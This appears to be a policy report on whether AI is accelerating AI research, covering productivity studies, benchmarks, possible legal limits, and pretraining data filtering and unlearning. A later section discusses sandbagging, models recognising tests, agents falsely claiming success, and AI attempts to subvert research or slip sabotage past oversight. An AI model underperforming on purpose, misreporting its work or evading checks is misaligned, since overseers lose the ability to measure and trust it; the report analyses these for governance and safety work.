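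Speeding up the kernel by 23% cut training time by only 1%, which implies that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, developers gain another 1% roughly every three days. The saving was a recursive gain, since it made later models cheaper to train, but it was very small. The saving in labour may matter more, because tuning a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

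A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. In two days, the system had also found better rules for deciding which data a computer keeps in its cache, a task that previously took people months. The paper gave no new figure for Gemini's training, and many of its examples came from other fields. The system cut the errors of a DNA-sequencing model by 30%, and raised the share of power-grid problems for which another model could find a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

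Google put AlphaEvolve on general sale in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists FM Logistic and the payments company Klarna among its customers. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4%. Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest model-training pipelines after AlphaEvolve had tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Both companies used the same product, each with its own starting program and evaluator.

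AlphaEvolve still depends on human judgement, because people decide what counts as success when they write the evaluator. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until the search produced valid solutions.

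### Speed-ups on easy and hard targets

Anthropic's test of how much each new Claude model can speed up a small training program shows how fast this kind of skill is improving. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result does not imply that real training runs would become 52 times as fast. Google's engineers had presumably tuned Gemini's kernel carefully before AlphaEvolve sped it up by 23%.

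Anthropic also gave Claude agents a research problem with a fixed score, which measured how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, for roughly $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

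Public contests are a harder test, because many people have already removed the obvious waste. In the nanoGPT contest, entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware as quickly as they can. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts five contributions credited to AI, which account for a fairly small share of the progress. In a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system cut the record time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not unusually large for that contest. METR gathered seven such histories of optimisation, including those of a chess engine and of solvers for scheduling problems, and found no clear acceleration in any of them by August 2026.

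Coding skill had a much more visible effect on computer security. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of these. METR suggests several reasons why optimisation might lag, including lower spending on AI, harder problems and secrecy. Secrecy could matter a great deal in AI research, because companies may not announce every gain. OpenAI did report that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had run a training process that made its systems over 15% more efficient at generating text. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled fits the secrecy explanation but doesn't prove it.

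### How much extra code is worth

Company figures on AI-written code are high but hard to interpret. At Anthropic, Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI writing in only 17% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) in the public repositories of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. The figures do not conflict, because much AI use leaves no trace and Anthropic's internal code is not public. However, outsiders can check only the 17% figure.

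The best-known experiment on whether AI makes programmers faster is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Quartz, 2026).

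METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for developers who had also taken part in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included no effect. Many developers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they might have to do them without it. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task. In its February update, METR (2026) calls the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up. The trials are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

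A longer study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed one software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, comparing the change in each developer's output after they first used AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold by April 2026. The study's more cautious main estimate of AI's contribution is 1.46-fold. Two other methods, which averaged the effect over the whole period since adoption, gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He, Agarwal and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

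The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra work did not come just from splitting changes into smaller pieces. But each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review took over much of the work, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues say that none of these figures measures the value of the added code.

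*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to measuring value. It matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, with records of their AI use, and compared AI users with similar non-users. Commits, which are saved changes to a project, rose by 40% with autocomplete tools, 140% once interactive agents were added, and 180% with autonomous agents as well. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% rise led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. App stores gained new apps, but total usage did not rise. The study covers only public code, and some of the extra code may not have been released yet.

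Thomas Kwa's calculation for Anthropic suggests how much of this loss applies to AI research. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and code and other work can partly substitute for each other, an eightfold rise in code raises the researcher's output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Research also needs compute. If labour has a weight of 55% and compute 45%, overall research speeds up by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. Kwa then allows for wordier AI code, which could reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. In his version of the model where AI helps less with important code, researchers' output roughly doubles, and overall research speeds up by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5.

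| Setting | Rise in code | Rise in later output |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub developers with interactive agents, as IT Brew reports | 741% more lines | 65% more pull requests, 20% more releases |
| GitHub developers with all three generations of tools, in the study by Demirer and colleagues | 180% more commits | 50% more projects, 30% more releases |
| Anthropic, on Kwa's main assumptions | 8 times the lines | 2.8 times the output per researcher, 1.8 times the research |

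Estimates disagree about how easily extra code makes up for scarce human work. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. That value would cap the gain at 26% in the effort formula used earlier for labour and compute, with equal weights, no matter how much code AI wrote, unless people also did more of the other work. In Kwa's model, if the elasticity between coding and other work were 0.25, Claude would have to make coding about 270 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, which is hard to believe. So either AI developers turn code into results more easily than most programmers do, or the eightfold figure is much too high.

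Both explanations have some support. Experimental code doesn't need customers and often doesn't need maintenance. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, and experimental code is probably more like the newer code. But Anthropic accepts that counting lines of code overstates the gain. Brand (2026) also found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that on a leading preprint site, AI papers have multiplied faster than papers in other fields, while papers do not seem to contain more results.

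### Does mathematics transfer?

In 2026 AI achieved much more in pure mathematics than in the public machine learning contests, but few of the results concern machine learning. METR lists three solutions to well-known open problems:

- A mathematician named Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map made of polynomials has an inverse of the same kind.
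- OpenAI's Astra constructed a group, a kind of algebraic structure, that finite permutations cannot approximate.
- Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled a question in number theory about how much a sieve can leave behind.

None of these results helps a developer train a neural network.

Matrix multiplication is closer to AI research, because neural networks spend most of their computing on it. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. When the new method is applied recursively to n×n matrices, the number of operations grows as n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for the old one. The theoretical record is about n^2.37, and people proved every improvement that led to it. Gemini's faster training came from engineering that divided the work better across the hardware, not from a new theorem about multiplication.

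How AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method is more relevant to AI research than the method itself. AlphaEvolve redesigned a search procedure that works much like neural network training, changing the optimiser, the starting weights and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). AI researchers adjust the same components in a training run. The overlap with AI research is therefore in designing and coding numerical experiments, and the ability to prove theorems played little part.

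Skill at proofs might still transfer to AI research as general reasoning. METR quotes Anthropic's account of a non-mathematician employee who told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and left the mathematical choices to the model. A model that can choose promising directions in a proof might also choose promising experiments. But METR cautions that even when the prompt is simple, expertise may have gone into choosing the problem, training the model or checking the answer.

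The public record does not yet show much transfer to AI research. Discovery in mathematics has probably sped up somewhat, while progress in the public optimisation contests has not. One likely reason is that a proof needs no experiment, and software can check some proofs with little computation. An idea for a better training run has to be tried on chips, and a success at small scale may fail at full size. A company could test transfer by giving one copy of a model extra training in mathematics alone and comparing it with an unchanged copy on AI research tasks.

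### Ban the skill or ban the use

Legislators who want to stop today's acceleration of AI research, and not only its full automation, have to ban either the coding skill behind that acceleration or the use of that skill in AI development.

A ban on coding skill would apply to a capable model before anyone used it, but the limit would have to be low. Even autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%, so a limit that allowed today's popular coding agents would leave AI developers with most of the help they now get. More than 70% of software developers reported using AI daily in 2026, according to a survey that He and colleagues cite. Many users work outside software companies. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers, 20% used agents that write and run their analysis code.

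The ban would also take a strong tool away from people who repair software. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks of use on important systems. Attackers would lose the tool too, unless they broke the law and got a model that predated it. In return, the ban would remove a speed-up to AI research of between 1.4 and 1.8 times, by Kwa's figures. Adding mathematics to the ban would hurt mathematicians considerably, and there is little evidence that it would slow AI research.

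Banning the use would spare nearly all of these people and mostly burden a few large developers. Lawmakers would still have to define AI development, and AlphaEvolve's uses show why that is awkward. Klarna used it to train a model for a payments business, and the DNA-sequencing tool it improved is also an AI model. A definition limited to frontier models would exclude both, but it would not settle how to treat Google's scheduling rule, which frees computing power for Gemini and every other Google service.

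Enforcement would also be difficult. AlphaEvolve's customers can run the evaluator on their own machines, so Google sees the programs but may not see the test that scores them. Google may not be able to tell from a program alone what it is for, since a faster matrix kernel could serve a weather model or a language model. A filter like the one on Anthropic's Fable 5 restricts customers but not the company that owns the model, so a law would still need inspectors at that company.

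At Anthropic, a ban would have to separate permitted from prohibited uses of AI within ordinary engineering work. The company reports that when an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally take two to three days. An engineer might call this routine maintenance, but it also put the company's research back on schedule sooner. A law that allowed such repairs would leave much of AI's speed-up of research in place, while one that prohibited them would require staff to maintain by hand code that Claude had mostly written.

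## Can research ability be measured separately from general capability?

A ban on AI research ability needs a test that distinguishes a model that is strong at AI research from one that is simply strong at everything. Otherwise the ban would remove the same models as a limit on general capability, including the one the chemist uses.

### What a separate measurement would mean

Suppose a regulator tests many models on a set of AI research tasks and compares their scores with a general capability index. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0 if neither helps predict the other, and 1 if each predicts the other exactly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation that the two have in common. A correlation of 0.9 gives a share of 0.9², or 81%, which leaves 19% for whatever is particular to AI research.

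Suppose also that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and that the chemist wants a model two standard deviations above average on the general index, or in about the top 2%. Its expected research score is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of √0.19, or about 0.44. For the model to be no better than average at AI research, its score would have to fall more than four typical errors below that prediction, which would happen by chance to roughly one such model in 50,000. So almost any limit that blocked models strong at AI research would also block models as capable as the one the chemist wants.

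Close to the limit, the two rules would differ more. If a regulator banned the tenth of models that scored highest on research, about seven in ten of them would also be in the top tenth on the general index. The other three in ten would not be banned under a rule that instead targeted the top tenth on the general index.

This calculation covers only models that companies have chosen to build. A high correlation could mean that nobody can build a model that is good at chemistry but poor at AI research, or only that nobody has tried.

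### The general factor in benchmark scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Cunningham and colleagues used as their measure of capability, rests on a simple formula. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a number α for how sharply scores rise with capability:

Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals a test's difficulty D scores 50%. If α is 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 88%, and one 10 points below scores 12%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores it has collected, so it can compare models that never took the same test. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

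*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, compared its single-number index with METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR chose the tasks to cover skills needed for research and software engineering, so the horizon is a rough measure of part of AI research ability. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. The median benchmark accounted for only 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, predicted the horizon worse than guessing the average would have.

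Scores on different benchmarks are also correlated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and benchmarks from different fields correlated nearly as strongly as benchmarks from the same field. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index was 0.90, and the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. The correlations with the index are partly circular because the index includes the benchmarks.

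Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for variation in benchmark scores that the general factor doesn't explain. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats this on the variation that remains. The largest component accounted for about half the variation. Every benchmark that contributed meaningfully to it had a positive weight, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

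The next component was barely larger than random data would produce. It was high for models good at operating computers and office tasks, and low for models good at interpreting video and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, which explains the paper's title. None of these components is a research factor. The analysis also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may make models look more alike than they are.

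### Two explanations for the general factor

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise scores on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, abilities are independent, but developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

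In a deep world, a ban that limits research ability also limits general capability, whatever the statute says. In a contingent world, a developer could stop spending on research skill and still improve the model's chemistry. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. The TasteVal results on designing experiments also fit this view, because the leading models' research taste has risen much faster per index point since December 2025 than it did before.

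The correlation also depends on the range of models compared. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A regulator cares about the best models of one year, and among those the index is less informative about the horizon. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists index scores and METR horizons for nine Claude, GPT and Gemini models from 2025 and 2026. The correlation between the index and the logarithm of the horizon is about 0.93 across all nine models, but about 0.3 among the five with the highest index scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 155.0 and 156.5 on the index, but their horizons were 719 and 342 minutes.

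Five models are too few to establish a correlation, and the longest horizons are the least certain because METR (2026) had few tasks left that the latest models could not do. Still, the usual figure of about 0.9 probably overstates how well a general index would predict research ability among frontier models. This supports the case for a separate limit, but it doesn't prove that the differences between frontier models come from research skill, since skill at any long programming task would produce the same differences.

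In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose publishing a profile of each model's uneven strengths and weaknesses, partly for use in governance. Epoch AI already publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. On its scale, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as a typical model that scores 160 overall (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

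An index for AI research could work in the same way, and a law could then limit how far a model's research score rises above its general score. But Epoch AI scales each specialized index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. If every company's models started improving at AI research twice as fast as at everything else, the gap between the two scores would not widen. Regulators could use the index to identify one company's unusually strong research model, but not the industry-wide change that people worried about recursive gains most want to detect.

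### Direct tests of AI research

In 2024 and 2025, researchers built three tests that are still standard references. RE-Bench sets research engineering problems that human experts also attempt. MLE-bench uses past competitions from Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to build the most accurate models. PaperBench requires agents to reproduce the results of published machine learning papers. Chan and colleagues, who built MLE-bench, note that a model may have seen competitions and papers from public sites during training.

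Tests like these saturate when most models get nearly everything right. According to Chan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and most of its tests of independent work by early 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). They concluded that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

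When its research tests saturated, Anthropic also began using general capability as a measure. It added its own version of the Epoch index to its policy evaluations with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. METR's assessment of Anthropic relies mainly on the same kind of index. Such an index is a reasonable way to measure the pace of progress, but relying on it means the best-documented attempt to judge an AI research threshold doesn't measure research ability separately.

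Newer tests leave more room to measure improvement. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks that about 60 AI researchers contributed to Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The tasks cover ten areas of AI development, including choosing training data, designing networks and making models run more efficiently. An agent starts from a working solution, can use up to 12 hours on an H100 chip, and submits a method that the examiners score on a hidden test. The agent's score is how much of the gap between the starting solution and a perfect result it closes. If the starting solution gets 11% of problems right and the agent's method gets 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 points, so its score is 71%.

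Thirteen models each attempted every task three times. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had the highest average score, 29.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4%, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 24.9%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. But the scores measure how far agents are from perfection, which may be unattainable. They don't show how agents compare with a good human researcher who has the same 12 hours of chip time.

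The average also hides differences that matter to a regulator. If all ten areas counted equally, a model that closed a third of the gap in nine areas and none of it in pretraining would average about 30%, much like today's leader. So would a model that closed 30% of the gap in every area. The two might contribute very differently to the next model, but a limit on the average would treat them the same.

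Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a different sort of test, from Epoch AI. Agents have to find a new training method that improves a model as much as the method in a recent paper they have never seen. In the paper's method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, the best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye also warn that AI will claim success, so an examiner can't rely on an agent's own report. So far the test uses a single human discovery, and an agent might do better or worse with another.

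Claude Opus 5.5 used less than half the compute of the best human expert on TasteVal, but closed only about a quarter of the gap on RSI Bench. Both results can be right, because the tests set different problems and measure performance differently. If research ability is a separate quantity, scores on different research tests should agree more closely with one another than with a general capability index. The evidence on research taste is not encouraging, since TasteVal and Kanke's study favoured different models.

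RSI Bench and the general index could be compared directly, but 13 models are too few to estimate their correlation precisely. If the correlation were 0.9, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.69 to 0.97, so the two measures could share anywhere from 48% to 94% of their variation. A limit on research ability would differ substantially from a limit on general capability if the shared variation were near 48%, but the two would be nearly the same rule if it were near 94%.

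### Measures of how companies use AI

A company's records can show how much research its models do, without anyone deciding whether research ability is separate from general capability. According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses the scale from Epoch AI's list of research tasks, Claude led 26% of the company's research in August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues report that this share had been under 1% in February, and that by August AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

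Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If it used a newer model in August than in February, part of the change could come from the newer model giving higher ratings for the same work. The way a company divides its work into tasks can also change the result. If an index counts every task equally and AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, splitting each of those 26 in two raises AI's share to 52 of 126, or 41%, although nobody works differently.

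OpenAI publishes success rates for research tasks that its staff give to agents. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. In a breakdown by type of task, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

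OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If easy tasks rose from 5% of delegated tasks in March to 43% in October, overall success would rise from 23% to 46% even if the agents had not improved. A shift that large is unlikely, but a company that wanted to stay below a legal limit could lower its agents' overall success rate somewhat by delegating harder tasks.

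Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of use are more reliable than benchmarks. He says that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters predicted from METR's time horizons. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. Another possible reason is that companies take time to use what a new model can do. Either way, a law based on records of use would take effect later than one based on benchmarks.

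Surveys also have weaknesses. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised the staff survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey covered 16 people, so one answer was 6% of the total. Chan and colleagues add that people may stop reporting gains from tasks that AI has taken over, because they no longer think of those tasks as part of their job.

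OpenAI has polled its staff on whether they would choose AI models over other resources. In one poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a human mid-career engineer assisted by a 2024 model, a comparison that resembles the High level in OpenAI's 2025 framework. In another, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. Staff have less reason to exaggerate when they must say what they would give up, though the trades were hypothetical.

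Pretraining researchers also credited every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said they developed some of the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These accounts are a closer measure of research taste than the number of lines of code, but they depend on how each researcher remembers a conversation.

### Fourteen measures of automation

In their March 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, which they group by how a company would collect them:

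- **Experiments:** scores on AI research tests; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; attempts to get sabotage past a company's oversight; tests for misaligned behaviour; and the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance.
- **Surveys:** how much faster staff think AI makes them, and how far AI contributes to high-stakes decisions.
- **Records of daily work:** how researchers spend their time, how many faults AI-made work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert research.
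- **Records of the organisation:** the number of researchers, how the company uses its compute, the share of research spending that goes on compute, and a list of actions that AI may take without human approval.

Several of these indicators could mislead a regulator. A company might need fewer researchers as AI takes over their work, but Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so staff numbers could keep rising. Spending on compute can grow because a company is training larger models. A fall in the compute needed for a given score shows that efficiency has improved, but not why.

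Bodkin and colleagues say the metrics lag because most record automation that has already happened, and that nobody knows what value would indicate excessive risk. They also say that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value of its own metrics that would trigger a limit. Chan and colleagues want companies to track several metrics together and governments to set up confidential reporting. These measures require less precision than a ban.

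### The measures as legal triggers

A court or an agency needs more from a measure than a researcher does. A developer should not be able to adjust the measure at will, and an outsider should be able to check it. It should work even if a model underperforms on purpose, and it should detect research ability before anyone uses that ability.

| Measure | Can the developer influence it? | Can a model underperform on purpose? | Does it register before use? | Can an outsider check it? |
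|---|---|---|---|---|
| General index | Yes, by training for the benchmarks or against them | Yes, but it would have to do so on many tests at once | Yes, once the model exists | Yes, with access to the model |
| Research tests such as RSI Bench | Yes, through training and the effort settings it supplies | Yes | Yes, once the model exists | Yes, with access to the unrestricted model |
| R&D Automation Index | Yes, through how it divides and rates the work | Yes, but only by doing less research | No | Only with internal records |
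| Staff surveys | Yes, through wording and the choice of staff | Yes, but only by helping staff less | No | Only by questioning staff independently |
| Time, compute and spending records | Partly, through how it classifies the work | Yes, but only by doing less research | No | Yes, with an audit |
| List of actions that AI may take alone | Yes, but a false list would conflict with system logs | No | Yes, if the company must file it first | Yes, against the logs |

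If a law relied on records of use, a model that held back during ordinary research would matter much less, because it would also speed up the research less. But such records don't cover a capable model that nobody has used yet. METR points out that automated AI research can create risks before a company releases a model to the public, so a rule that depends on testing has to apply before internal use.

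RSI Bench has 45 tasks with three attempts each and a maximum of 12 chip-hours per attempt, so a full test takes at most 1,620 chip-hours, or about four days on a cluster of 16 H100s. Setting the limit would be harder. Under a limit of 25%, GPT-6 Astra would have been legal with its score of 24.9%, but a model that scored a fraction of a point higher would not. Three attempts per task may not separate two such models reliably, so a criminal law would need a margin wide enough that nobody went to prison because of chance variation in scores.

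A list of permitted actions avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a score. A law could bar AI systems from starting training runs above a certain size without a named person's approval, and inspectors could check the list against the company's computer logs. But such a list limits what a system is allowed to do rather than its research ability, and a company could change the permissions in an afternoon.

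### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is sandbagging when it does worse on a test than it could. This can happen because training has given the model a goal that a low score would serve, or because its developer has trained it to do badly on research problems. METR maintains MALT, a dataset of behaviours that undermine evaluations, including sandbagging. Chan and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them.

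A ban would make the developer's part in this more important. Companies now advertise high benchmark scores, so they have a reason to get the best out of a model. If a high research score made a model illegal, they would have a reason to keep the score low. They could supply weaker agent software, set a low limit on how long the model thinks, or add a filter like the one that Anthropic briefly planned for Fable 5. An outsider who tested the filtered version would not be measuring the model's full ability.

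Deliberate underperformance would be hard to recognise from a model's work. Yi and Gosai report that agents failed on RSI Bench partly because they stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts. A model that was holding back might do the same. Examiners could briefly train the model on similar practice problems. If its score then rose far more than so little training usually achieves, it probably had the skill already. Examiners would need access to the model's weights, or a company willing to run the training under supervision.

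The correlation with general capability makes a separate limit on research ability hard to justify, but it would help to enforce one. If research scores normally track the general index at 0.9, a model that scores far below its prediction warrants investigation. If examiners investigated every model more than two typical errors below its prediction, they would investigate about one in 44 models that weren't hiding ability. With 13 such models, the chance of at least one false alarm would be roughly one in four. A model could still hide almost 0.9 standard deviations of research ability without being investigated.

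The check can't distinguish hidden research ability from missing ability. A model that was excellent at chemistry but really had little skill at AI research would also score far below the prediction, and its developer would have to convince examiners that the skill wasn't hidden. The strongest evidence would be a record of how the developer trained the model.

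## Withholding machine learning data and training tasks from models

A developer who claims that a model has little skill at AI research could support the claim by showing that the model's training left the subject out. The developer would keep machine learning papers and code out of the pretraining text, keep AI research problems out of the practice tasks, and train the model on everything else. If the resulting model were strong at chemistry but weak at AI research, a ban on research ability would take much less away from other users. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tried this with machine learning. Researchers have tried it with biology and medicine, which are probably easier to separate from everything else a model learns.

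### How a developer could leave a skill out

To filter pretraining data, a developer first trains a small model, called a classifier, on examples of machine learning text and other text so that it can tell them apart. The classifier then scores every document, and the developer discards those that score above a threshold and pretrains on the rest. A lower threshold removes more machine learning text but also more text about statistics, programming and engineering.

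Reinforcement learning needs its own filter, because a model can learn skills through practice even if it never read about them. The developer would have to leave out practice tasks in which the model trains, tests or speeds up a neural network, as well as recordings of the developer's own researchers at work.

Another approach is to train the model on everything and remove the unwanted knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. In one common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the developer feeds the trained model text on the unwanted subject and adjusts the weights until the model's internal signals for that text point in a random direction, while training it to keep its signals for other text unchanged. This takes little compute because the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining.

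The last method confines the knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a network for biology before training began. The training then followed these rules:

1. When the model reads text labelled as biology, training adjusts only the reserved weights.
2. When it reads text labelled as something else, the software switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
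3. When the label is uncertain, training goes on as usual.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

### Experiments with biology and medicine

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that lacked knowledge useful for making biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). Their filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. The strict version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked flagged documents during the final phase and kept about half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

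O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about harmless but related biology, such as which mutations helped a flu virus spread through the air. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

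To test whether the filtered models could acquire the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on 305 million tokens of specialist biology text. The models resisted learning it through 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those later safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

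Anthropic found a smaller effect when it filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The filter therefore removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect. Scores for code, prose and general knowledge did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret. Chen and colleagues also took the classifier that was best at sorting artificial examples and added it as a second check on real text. It did not help, and the model's dangerous knowledge slightly increased, so performance on artificial examples may be a poor basis for certifying a filter.

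Filtering can also remove individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models learn enough medicine to measure. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides. The stricter version of the filter replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model neither saw them nor learned to predict them. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were discarded instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical licensing questions, did slightly worse at biology, and lost nothing measurable in other subjects.

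Shilov and colleagues tested their method of reserved weights on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. The final model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, and its loss of general knowledge was about what a 5% cut in training compute would cause. The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a separate test that treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of Spanish. Plain filtering would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

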